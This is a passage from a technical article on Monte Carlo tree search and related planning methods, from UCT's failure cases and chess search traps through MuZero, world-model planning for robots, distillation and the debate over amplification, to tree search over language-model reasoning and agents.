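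*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a far worse tree, which works like a walk of 20 steps with an exit at each step. Leaving at the first exit pays 0.95, leaving at the second pays 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Completing the walk pays 1. Every step along the best path makes the prospects look worse until the end.

UCT continues past an exit only when the continuing branch's larger exploration bonus makes up for its lower average reward. The bonus is larger only if that branch has had fewer visits than the exit, so each node on the path needs at least twice as many visits as the next. Over 20 steps, this requires at least 2<sup>20</sup> simulations, or about a million. Choosing by coin flip at each exit would also reach the end about once in a million attempts.

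The logarithm in the bonus then greatly increases the number of visits required. The gap between the two averages is at least 0.05. With Coquelin and Munos's bonus, in which c is √2, a branch with *n* visits can close that gap only after its parent has at least e<sup>n/800</sup> visits. Doubling alone gives the node three steps into the walk over 130,000 visits, so the node before it needs more than 10<sup>71</sup>. Coquelin and Munos describe the growth as a tower of D − 1 nested exponentials. Their derivation loses some factors of D, so their exact bounds are unreliable, but the count above doesn't depend on those steps.

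They also propose a safer rule with much larger bonuses near the root. It avoids the disaster, but it is slow even on easy trees. If every ending on one side had a reward of 0 and every ending on the other had a reward of 1, the rule would still divide its visits almost evenly between the two sides for a time that grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

A more basic objection is that a planner may not need to behave like a gambler, who loses money on every bad pull, because simulating a bad move uses only computing time. Coulom made this point in 2006, arguing that at the root it doesn't matter how often the program searches bad moves as long as it finally selects a good one. Deeper in the tree, however, the program needs an accurate value to pass up. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, conclude that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for programs that plan one decision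 at a time.

### Moves that lose quickly

Coquelin and Munos designed their tree to be difficult, but difficult trees also arise naturally in chess. Suppose a move leaves the opponent 20 replies. Nineteen lead to a comfortable position worth 0.3 to the player who made the move, and one wins the game for the opponent, which is worth −1. A competent opponent will choose the winning reply, so the move is worth −1, but the average over the replies is 0.235, which makes the move look fine.

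If the opponent can win immediately, the search soon finds the winning reply, because the selection rule also favours the opponent's best moves. Visits shift to that reply, and the average value of the move that allowed it falls. But if the opponent needs three precise moves, each one of 20 options, a random continuation contains all three only once in 8,000 tries. Until the search has found the whole sequence, the first move scores no better for the opponent than any other, so the selection rule gives it no extra visits.

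Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call such a position a *search trap*. A move leads into a level-k trap if it leaves the opponent with a forced win k moves deep. Among positions from 200 grandmaster games, they found a trap within five moves in roughly 12% of those 47 moves into the game, counting each player's moves separately. They then ran UCT on boards with traps of different depths, using about as many nodes as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap. The table gives UCT's estimates on a scale where the correct value of a trap move is −1.

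| Depth of the trap | UCT's estimate for its preferred move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

When the trap was five or seven levels deep, UCT rated the losing move almost as highly as the move it ranked best. More simulations didn't reliably help. Even when Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and gave it ten times as many nodes as the exhaustive search, its estimate stayed above −0.15 for the level-5 trap. For the level-7 trap, some runs found the forced win and others failed. The simulations were going too deep. With a level-5 trap on the board, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time exploring promising-looking lines beyond the fifth level, although the forced win was shallower.

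This helps explain why early MCTS programs did well at Go and badly at chess. Territory across the whole board usually decides a game of Go, so one bad move seldom ends it within a few turns. A chess game depends on one piece, the king, and can end that quickly. Even in Go, Coulom reported that although Crazy Stone evaluated the whole board better than the program GNU Go, most of its losses to GNU Go came from tactical sequences too deep for it to search.

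Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used Stockfish, a strong chess engine, to measure how often choosing a move other than the best one changes the outcome. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives did. They also proved that UCT can make worse decisions with more search, even with a perfect evaluator. But for a budget of 1,000 simulations in a game whose outcomes are 1 and −1, the proof requires an exploration constant c of about 8,500. With c that large, UCT spreads its visits almost evenly regardless of its averages, so the theorem alone is weak evidence about sensibly tuned programs.

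Ramanujan and colleagues tested plain UCT, without a policy or value network, so their figures don't apply directly to AlphaZero, which uses both. A policy network that has learned a tactical pattern can give the opponent's winning reply a high prior, and the search then examines it at once. But if the network gives that reply a prior of 1%, then judging by the example with moves A, B and C, the search may not try it until more than a hundred simulations have passed through the position before it.

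### Tree search as optimization with a penalty

AlphaZero's selection rule began as an engineering heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let *y* be a set of probabilities, one for each action at a node. The search approximately finds the *y* that maximizes

Σ y(a)·Q(s,a) − λ·KL(P, y).

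The sum is the expected value of an action drawn from *y*. The second term penalizes moving away from the prior P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln(P(a)/y(a)) over actions drawn from the prior. The weight λ equals c·√N/(A + N), where A is the number of available actions and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the node.

With three actions and c = 2, λ is 0.49 after ten simulations, 0.19 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. A short search therefore stays close to the policy network's suggestions, and a long one relies mostly on the values it has found.

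Grill and colleagues proved that, if visit counts are treated as continuous, each new simulation goes to the action that most improves this objective. If the best *y* stays fixed, each action's share of visits comes within (A − 1)/(A + N) of its value in that *y*, counting one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. For three actions (A = 3) and 100 simulations (N = 100), the gap is less than two percentage points.

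The example with moves A, B and C also shows where the approximation is poor. After the sixth simulation, when the program has tried C once, the exact solution gives C a probability of 49%, but C's share of the visits is only 22%. By the tenth simulation, the figures are 53% and 46%. Visit counts change by only one at a time, so they lag when the program suddenly discovers a good move.

Grill and colleagues therefore computed the exact solution and used it in place of the visit counts for acting, searching and training. They compared this version with a scaled-down MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that plans with a learned environment model. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, their version did much better with five simulations per move, but the two performed similarly with about 24 or more.

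The penalty is a weak safety limit. Suppose the policy network gives a harmful action a prior of 1%, and the search raises it to 50% while shrinking the rest in proportion. The penalty term KL(P, y) is only about 0.64 nats, compared with about 1.61 nats in the other direction, which is the one usually used for best-of-N. The direction AlphaZero uses mainly penalises lowering the probability of actions that the prior favours, and adds little penalty for raising the probability of rare ones. The penalty also weakens as the search budget grows, because λ shrinks towards zero. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as probable as before, whereas a tree search that finds a high value behind a 1% action can end up playing that action every time.

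### How tree search differs from best-of-N

Best-of-N needs an evaluator for complete plans, and a developer who has unit tests for finished patches already has one. MCTS also needs estimates for unfinished plans. A value network can provide these, but it has to predict the results of work that hasn't been done yet. Another option is to continue each partial plan to its end and score the result. This requires generating the rest of the plan for each estimate, and the estimate depends on how well that continuation happened to go.

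MCTS can use information from partial plans to guide the rest of its search. Suppose the right plan has five steps and the generator proposes each right step 15% of the time. A single draw gets all five right with probability 0.15<sup>5</sup>, so best-of-N needs about 13,000 draws on average to find the plan. If the value estimates rise after each right step, a tree search can concentrate on the right first step, then look for the second, and so on, which takes far fewer attempts. However, the simulations have to run in sequence because each one depends on the results of earlier ones.

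This advantage becomes a disadvantage when early estimates are misleading. In Coquelin and Munos's tree, UCT avoids the best path because it learns from disappointing early results. Best-of-N would find that path with a few million draws if its generator flipped a fair coin at each step, because its draws are independent.

Best-of-N picks the plan with the highest score, so one mistaken score is enough to select a bad plan. MCTS instead averages the scores from all simulations through a branch, which reduces the effect of a single error. If one simulation returns 0.9 instead of the correct 0.1, and nine others through the same branch correctly return 0.1, the branch's average is 0.18.

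Coulom measured how accurately a Go program values positions when it passes the highest value at each node up the tree instead of the average. After 128 simulations, taking the maximum overestimated positions by 37 points on average, on a board with 81 points, because the move with the highest value had often just had lucky simulation results. Averaging underestimated them by about three points, since it also counted the bad moves the program had tried. With enough simulations, both errors fell below one point. Coulom settled on a mixture of the average and the value of the most-searched move, with more weight on the latter as simulations accumulated.

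Designers of language-model systems choose between these options by task. In their survey, Wei and colleagues list averages or sums as typical for mathematics, the maximum for code that tests can check, and the minimum for answers assembled from retrieved documents, where one bad part spoils the result. The maximum makes sense when the checker is reliable, since the user needs only one working program. When the checker is unreliable, the maximum has the same weakness as best-of-N, because it favors answers that the checker scores too high. The inflated score then influences every choice above it in the tree.

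Averaging does not correct errors that neighbouring states share. If a value network overrates every position with a certain pattern of stones, each simulation in a branch with such positions returns a score that is too high. The selection rule then sends more simulations there, and the program chooses the branch because it has the most visits. Underrating a branch can be just as harmful and leaves less evidence. If the first estimate is too low, the program rarely returns to that branch, so the best plan may start at a node with only one or two visits.

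## Planning with learned models, and training a network on search results

A chess or Go program can use the rules of the game to compute exactly which position follows each move. A robot arm reaching for a cup has no such rules, so developers train an environment model on recordings of what happened when robots moved. A search that uses this model can choose a plan that works in the model but fails in the real world. Developers also train networks on the results of searches, which is called distillation.

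### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo first trained its policy network on games between human experts, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi.

All three programs used the rules of the game during search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the rules to determine the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and stop the search at the end of a game. The paper's own program, MuZero, uses a learned network for all three tasks inside the search tree.

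| System | What people supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of Go, expert games | Policy and value networks |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Policy and value networks |
| AlphaZero | Rules of Go, chess and shogi | Policy and value networks |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the current position, real games to learn from | Policy and value networks, environment model |

Engineers wrote the search procedure by hand in all four systems.

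### Searching without the rules

MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns recent observations, such as board positions or video game frames, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and serves as the policy and value networks. Simulations run much as they do in AlphaZero, except that the program uses the second part to predict where a move leads.

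MuZero's hidden state only needs to contain what helps the program make its predictions, so it doesn't have to describe the board. During training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, computes the hidden state at its start and applies the next five actions in turn. At each step it compares its predictions with the reward the player received, the move probabilities the search had produced and the later result. An engineer can display any node of an AlphaZero tree as a board position, but can't do this with MuZero because its nodes are lists of numbers with no defined meaning.

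MuZero still has some access to the rules, because the game supplies the legal moves in the current position and the training games follow the real rules. Deeper in the tree, MuZero doesn't exclude illegal moves and can search past the end of a game. Illegal moves cause little trouble there because the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system, which did no planning, in 42 of them. In Go, the learned model worked as well as a perfect simulator, even in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there.

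### Planning for robot arms

An Atari player chooses among at most 18 actions, but a robot arm's movements vary continuously, so a search tree cannot have a branch for each one. Many robot planners instead use the *cross-entropy method*, which resembles repeating best-of-N several times with a better generator each time.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a clear example. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a network to encode video, using more than a million hours of it. They then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor, which takes the current camera image and an action and predicts the encoding of the next image. An operator sets the goal with a photograph, and the planner works as follows:

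1. It samples hundreds of candidate action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. It predicts the result of each one and measures how far the predicted encoding is from the encoding of the photograph.
3. It keeps the candidates that come closest, and moves the distribution's mean and spread to match them.
4. It samples again from the new distribution. After several rounds, it takes the mean as its plan.

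The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

In one comparison, the planner took 16 seconds to choose a single action, trying 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Cosmos, a model that predicts full video, took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data. The arms reached a target position every time, grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and moved a cup to a new place in 80%, but each task was attempted only 20 times. For the last task, people did part of the planning by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages.

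With scoring by photograph, developers do not have to write a reward for every task, but damage outside the camera's view does not affect the score.

Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), has a predictor with 8 billion parameters, up from about 300 million, and was trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. It plans using a single photograph of the final state as its goal. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. The rates for a model half the size were 60%, 30% and 21%. The planner had to find the intermediate stages without help, so the 27% doesn't mean that RoboJEPA is worse than V-JEPA 2 at moving objects.

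*LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to output actions and to predict their results, so the model can act directly or plan first by evaluating a sample of actions.

### When a planner exploits its model

Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans for reaching a cup, all of which would leave its hand 10 cm away. Its model predicts this correctly for 999 of them but wrongly predicts that the last one reaches the cup. The planner will always choose that plan, while an engineer who checks one plan at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

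Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that it doesn't depend on a particular search method. Any planner that concentrates on plans with good predicted results will also concentrate on plans that look good because of the model's errors, even if those errors are rare in ordinary data.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They ran the cross-entropy method on several published world models and tested the current plan in a simulator after every round. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall to reach its goal. The plans succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, but on only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 rounds, the outcomes predicted by the model kept improving. By round 30, the planner had abandoned a working plan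 for a failing one on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

The severity of the problem varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. In the task with the wall, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that didn't match the video frames, so cleaner data would have helped. Tian and colleagues also ran each plan to the end, whereas a robot that replans after every action, like V-JEPA 2's, has a chance to detect that it is off course.

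In the wall task, the model's predicted distance from the goal was barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that worked from plans that failed. Restricting actions to the range found in the training data reduced the lost problems from 52% to 37%. The same restriction made no difference in a task where a robot arm moved a cube, because nearly all the actions were already within that range. The model instead mispredicted what would happen when the robot performed those actions in the planned order.

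Tian and colleagues found a better check by training a small second network to estimate the movement between two consecutive predicted states. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the planner lowers the plan's score. In the wall task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model retrained on corrected labels.

Developers can also keep the search close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates near the actions of a trained policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead lets the planner propose unfamiliar plans, finds out what they actually lead to and retrains the model on the results.

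Retraining will not remove every error from a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that when a planner can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Exploitability in this sense may do little harm, because one reversed pair is enough to make a model exploitable, even if the two policies are almost equally good and the planner would never choose either.

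### Errors that grow with depth

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. A ten-step prediction is then correct 60% of the time, and a thirty-step prediction only 21%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, from 0 for perfect predictions to 1 for completely wrong ones. (Formally, δ is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state.) Let ε be the largest mistake in ranking that the designer will accept. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε in both the model and reality as long as the planning horizon is at most

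H = ½·[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon here is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the planner discounts rewards at each further step. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so a model that is 100 times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. This worst-case guarantee is proved for problems with finitely many states and actions. A planner may do well far beyond H. Engineers usually can't measure δ for a large network, because they would have to check every state.

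Experiments also show predictions becoming more overoptimistic over longer horizons. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the planners' predicted returns exceeded their actual returns by 2.05 to 2.19 points with a ten-step horizon, and by 2.41 to 2.56 points with a thirty-step horizon. Accumulated error explains only part of this gap, because most of it was already present at ten steps and the training method is designed to favour high value estimates.

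Training a model on its own predictions can help it plan. Zholus and colleagues first trained RoboJEPA this way with two-step predictions. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones. After they repeated the last phase of training with ten-step predictions and some higher-resolution images, larger models reliably did better than smaller ones. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still tended to get stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

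Depth can mislead a search even when its model of the environment is perfect. *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search* (Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues, 2026) used a network to estimate how many steps remained to the goal in puzzles with exact rules. The network overestimated the distance because it had learned from plans that were longer than necessary.

This distorts the search order of A*, which first extends the plan with the smallest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose two partial plans both lead to 20-step solutions, and the network overestimates the remaining steps by 50%. The first has taken 4 steps and has 16 left, so its total is 4 + 24 = 28. The second has taken 16 steps and has 4 left, so its total is 16 + 6 = 22. A* extends the second plan although the first is just as good. It therefore keeps extending plans that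 are already long instead of exploring alternatives near the start, where a different choice could save the most steps.

Gieselmann and colleagues' search, OCLGen, avoids this by comparing only partial plans of the same length. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, it found a shortest plan for 528 of 630 problems, compared with 366 without this restriction. Because the rules were exact, the misjudged distances added steps to plans but never made a plan fail when carried out.

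### Training the network to match the search

AlphaZero and MuZero repeatedly search from many positions, train their policy network to predict the search's choices, and use the improved network in the next searches. They also train their value network on the results of the games.

In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the policy network gave C, the best move, a prior of only 15%. After ten simulations, A had four visits, B had one and C had five. The program uses these shares of the visits as its training target, so the network should now give A 40%, B 10% and C 50%. If it learns this exactly, the next search tries C first and gives it eight of its ten visits. Five simulations are now enough to choose C, whereas the first search had not tried C at all by then.

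Even a small search can be useful for training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions, and it still learned to play well. More simulations during training gave much better results, while a version that learned without search ended with a far lower score. MuZero can also use its latest network to search positions from past games again, which provides better training targets without playing new games.

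Gieselmann and colleagues measured the loop round by round. In each round, they searched for plans on 3,000 new problems and trained their networks on the results. They then tested the plan-writing network without tree search, keeping the shortest valid plan out of ten. The table gives the average plan length on Blocksworld.

| Rounds of training | Network trained on OCLGen's plans | Network trained on MCTS plans |
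|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 1 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 41.8 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 53.2 |

Better search produced a better network, which then improved the search. After three rounds, OCLGen found a shortest plan for all 630 problems with a known optimum. The average error of the network that estimates distance also fell, from 4.07 steps to 0.66 on Blocksworld.

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, distillation shortened the plans but also lowered the share of problems that the network solved in ten attempts, from 95.8% to 93.4%. Gieselmann and colleagues suspect that training made the network's attempts less varied. Running the full search with the distilled network raised the share to 99.8%.

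Distillation can make search at decision time less necessary. By the end of training, MuZero played Atari games well using its policy network alone. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict evaluations that the chess engine Stockfish had already produced by searching, and the network played strong chess without searching ahead.

The loop also passes on mistakes. If C's high value in the example came from an error in the value network, training would still raise C's prior, and the next search would begin with the bad move. In a board game, the program eventually plays C, loses, and learns from the loss, but many real tasks have no final result that shows so clearly whether a plan was good.

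### Can distillation be both safe and competitive?

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) saw this loop as a possible model for building safe AI. He proposed replacing tree search with *capability amplification*, a different way of improving a policy. A system that can answer only simple questions could answer a harder one by breaking it into pieces, answering each piece and combining the results. This takes many calls to the system, so developers would train it to give the combined answer directly. The improved system could then answer even harder questions in the same way.

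Christiano argued that reinforcement learning needs a reward function that captures what people care about, and that it isn't clear where to get one. His scheme instead needs a way to make a policy more capable while keeping it aligned with what people want. If each round preserves alignment, developers could repeat the process until the system is very powerful. He did not think MCTS would work for this outside games. Ofer, a commenter on the post, explained that MCTS maximizes whatever function it receives, and strong maximization of an imperfect function doesn't preserve alignment. Christiano hoped that giving an aligned policy more time to think might preserve it.

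The dispute in the comments was about distillation. Even if the slow process gives safe answers, a network trained to copy it may match those answers on the training questions and behave differently on others. Ofer thought the hardest part of the scheme was making this step safe. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed him to an earlier post by Christiano on possible remedies, including searching for inputs that make the network misbehave, proving properties of the network, and building tools to understand its internals.

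Ofer accepted that such methods could help create aligned systems, but doubted that the results could compete with systems built without safety restrictions. He roughly estimated a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned general AI through this process in at most twice the time it would need to build general AI as fast as possible, and a 30% chance that it could do so in at most ten times as long. He assumed that the distillation step would use only supervised learning and whatever was needed to make it safe. Letting humans take part in that step might give a better result.

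Wei Dai held a similar view, reasoning that a developer who optimizes only for efficiency will probably get more of it than one who must also ensure safety. But he noted that Christiano was more optimistic and had more detailed arguments, and wondered whether to defer to him. In the earlier post, Christiano had called all the remedies very difficult but said he knew of no convincing reason they must fail. His replies under this post didn't address Ofer's objection to distillation, but he agreed with a third commenter, Charlie Steiner, that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than his own scheme. Steiner argued that the network's predictions stay tied to reality because somebody eventually wins each game.

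Ofer's numbers are guesses, and he said he knew of no strong evidence either way. Safety restrictions will probably slow development, but it isn't clear by how much. Developers might accept a 10% delay voluntarily, whereas a tenfold delay would probably require governments to stop less careful competitors. Ofer expected that some policy of this kind would be necessary. Wei Dai worried that research wouldn't settle the question in time. If research on a safe form of distillation stalls, the problem may be too hard, or researchers may have chosen the wrong approach or started too early.

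## Search in systems built on language models

In a tree search over text, a language model writes the possible next steps. A pure reasoning task needs no learned environment model, because adding a sentence to a text has only one result, the longer text. There is also no opponent, so the program doesn't flip the sign of the values between levels. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the single-agent form of MCTS in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. The search is difficult because there are many possible continuations and because unfinished arguments are hard to score.

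### What a node contains

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues sort systems by what each node of the tree holds. Suppose a model is trying to fix a bug. A *trace-based* node holds everything the model has written so far, such as the first two paragraphs of a diagnosis, and each branch adds another paragraph. A *state-action* node holds one situation and one move, such as the current files and the command that runs the tests. A *terminal-state* node holds a complete patch, and each branch rewrites it. Small steps let the evaluator catch a mistake before the model has finished a draft, but they make the tree larger than it would be with whole drafts.

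Text generation has far more options at each step than a board game. Go has at most 361 moves per turn, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10<sup>150</sup> different 30-token sequences. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list, so the program samples a handful and searches only among those.

This can exclude the right path from the start. In the earlier example of a five-step plan, the generator proposes each right step 15% of the time. Five samples at a node include the right step 56% of the time, so a tree with five branches per node can contain the complete plan only 5% of the time. With 20 branches per node, this rises to 82%. UCT's guarantee that it will eventually try every action covers only the actions in the tree. Two branches may also contain the same step in different words, and the program then spends visits on both as if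 they were different.

The evaluator is usually the weakest part. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, but no such rules determine whether a partial argument is likely to succeed. An *outcome reward model* scores only complete answers, while a *process reward model* scores individual steps and so can guide the search sooner. Labelling steps by hand takes a lot of work. A program can label them instead by continuing from each step many times and counting the correct answers, but correct answers reached by chance make these labels noisy. Other systems use the generator to score its own steps, or add several scores together. Wei and colleagues identify reward quality and the amount of computation required as the two main bottlenecks, and note that with a poor evaluator, extra simulations can reduce accuracy.

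### A tree of reasoning steps

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, built a trace-based system for mathematics from two small models, a policy model and an evaluator, each with about 7 billion parameters. It extends a solution as follows:

1. The policy model writes several candidates for the next step. Each consists of Python code with the reasoning as a comment.
2. The program adds each candidate to the code from the earlier steps, runs it and discards any candidate that fails to run.
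3. The evaluator scores the remaining candidates, and UCT chooses which one to continue.
4. When a solution reaches a final answer, the program updates the averages along its path. During training it uses an answer key, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Running the code removes some bad steps, but a step that applies the wrong theorem can run without an error, so the system still depends on its evaluator. Guan and colleagues found that the search averages separated good steps from bad ones but were too noisy to use as exact scores, so they trained the evaluator on comparisons instead. At each point in a solution, they took the two highest-scoring candidates that led to correct answers and the two lowest-scoring candidates that led to wrong ones, and trained the evaluator to rank the first pair above the second. They call this evaluator a *process preference model*.

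rStar-Math describes four rounds of search and training on 747,000 math problems. The search found a correct answer for 60% of the problems in the first round and 90% in the fourth. The researchers checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that 19 had wrong answers in the dataset. According to the abstract, the system was built without distillation from superior models, but in the first round the researchers trained the small policy model on solutions from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has 236 billion parameters.

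The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American exam for strong high-school students. In every row except the last, the search and best-of-N each used eight complete solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained policy, one attempt | 78.4% | 26.7% |
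| Trained policy, best-of-N with an outcome reward model | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained policy, tree search with the process preference model | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| The same search with 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |

The comparison with best-of-N changes both the evaluator and the search, so it can't show how much the tree itself contributed. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues changed only the evaluator, keeping the first-round policy but replacing the first-round evaluator with the fourth-round one. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. Using the fourth-round policy as well added only 6.7 more points, or two problems.

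### An agent that searches by acting

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applied MCTS to agents that use websites and search tools. Its results are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the 2026 survey still lists the method, known as LATS, as a reference design for agents.

One test used WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products. The agent receives a request for a product with certain features, and its actions are searches and clicks. LATS chooses a page to continue from by UCT, and the language model proposes five actions there. The program carries out each one and records the page that the store returns. The same model then scores each new state, and the program computes

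V = λ·LM + (1 − λ)·SC.

LM is the model's score. SC (self-consistency) is higher for actions the model proposed more than once, and λ sets the balance between LM and SC. The program follows the most promising actions until the agent buys something, then updates the averages along the path. If the purchase doesn't match the request, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the program includes the note in later prompts.

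With 30 attempts per request, LATS met every condition on 38% of requests. ReAct, a simpler agent that acts without a tree, succeeded on 28% with one attempt and 32% with the best of 30. The test had only 50 requests, so the gap between 32% and 38% is three purchases. Human experts succeeded on about 60%.

The gains were larger on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. LATS answered 63% of 100 questions correctly, while ReAct reached 42% even with 250 attempts per question. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scores from LATS, its accuracy fell to 37%, so here too the search depended on its evaluator. However, the test environment reported whether each submitted answer was correct, which an ordinary user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

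LATS takes actions and observes their results instead of predicting them, then goes back to an earlier state to try something else. In a conversation, the program can go back by restoring the earlier text, but that doesn't undo a payment. In a live store, a search with 30 attempts could place 30 orders. A developer would have to run the search in a copy of the store or predict the results with an environment model, and the second option brings back the prediction errors of learned models.

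### A prover with an exact checker

AlphaProof avoids that problem because a step in a proof has no side effects. It adapts AlphaZero to search for proofs that the Lean checker accepts. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the system in July, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

A state in AlphaProof's tree is what remains to be proved, and an action is a *tactic*, a Lean command such as one that starts a proof by induction. A network proposes tactics and estimates how much work is left. Lean applies each tactic and returns the exact new state. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the system has to prove all of them, so the tree search values the split by its hardest subgoal, even if the others are trivial.

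For training, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements, since one problem can be translated in many ways. A faulty translation can still be useful in training because Lean can check a proof of the statement even if it doesn't match the original problem. AlphaProof also trains while it works on the hardest problems. It generates variants of the problem, learns from its attempts to prove them and returns to the original with an improved network. Part of the computation available for search is therefore used to update the generator and the evaluator.

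At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one. With a fourth solution from the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, the total was equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that people first translated the problems into Lean by hand and that the work took several days of computation. Contestants have nine hours. This 2024 result doesn't indicate what provers can do now.

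If AlphaProof's value network overrates a tactic, the search wastes time on a dead end, but Lean still rejects any invalid proof, whereas rStar-Math can return a wrong solution as the answer if its evaluator overrates it. Lean can't determine whether a formal statement matches the question a mathematician had in mind, so somebody still has to check the translation.

### A new attempt or a better draft

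When each node is a complete draft, the program has to decide whether to improve an existing draft or start a new one. A fixed branching factor determines this in advance. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), by Inoue, Misaki and colleagues at Sakana AI, proposed AB-MCTS ("adaptive branching" MCTS), which makes the decision at every node.

At each node, the program can refine an existing draft or generate a new one. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the score it expects to get. It draws one random value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw, a method called *Thompson sampling*. An option with an uncertain score sometimes produces a high draw, so the program keeps testing it. If the first patch for a bug passes nine of ten tests, the program will probably refine it. If three patches pass only one test each, the program is more likely to generate a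 new one.

AB-MCTS did not do well in a later test with small budgets. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compared search methods with budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 generated tokens per problem. On the hardest problems from a subset of MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, one version of AB-MCTS averaged 32.6%, while plain repeated sampling, with the same reward model choosing the answer, averaged 42.7%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the two were almost equal, at 76.2% and 76.5%.

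Miyamoto and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the new test and the conditions in which Inoue and colleagues had found the method most effective, which were larger budgets and richer feedback. The reward model in the new test often gave scores close to the minimum or maximum. Such scores can identify a bad draft but offer little help in choosing which of several promising drafts to refine.

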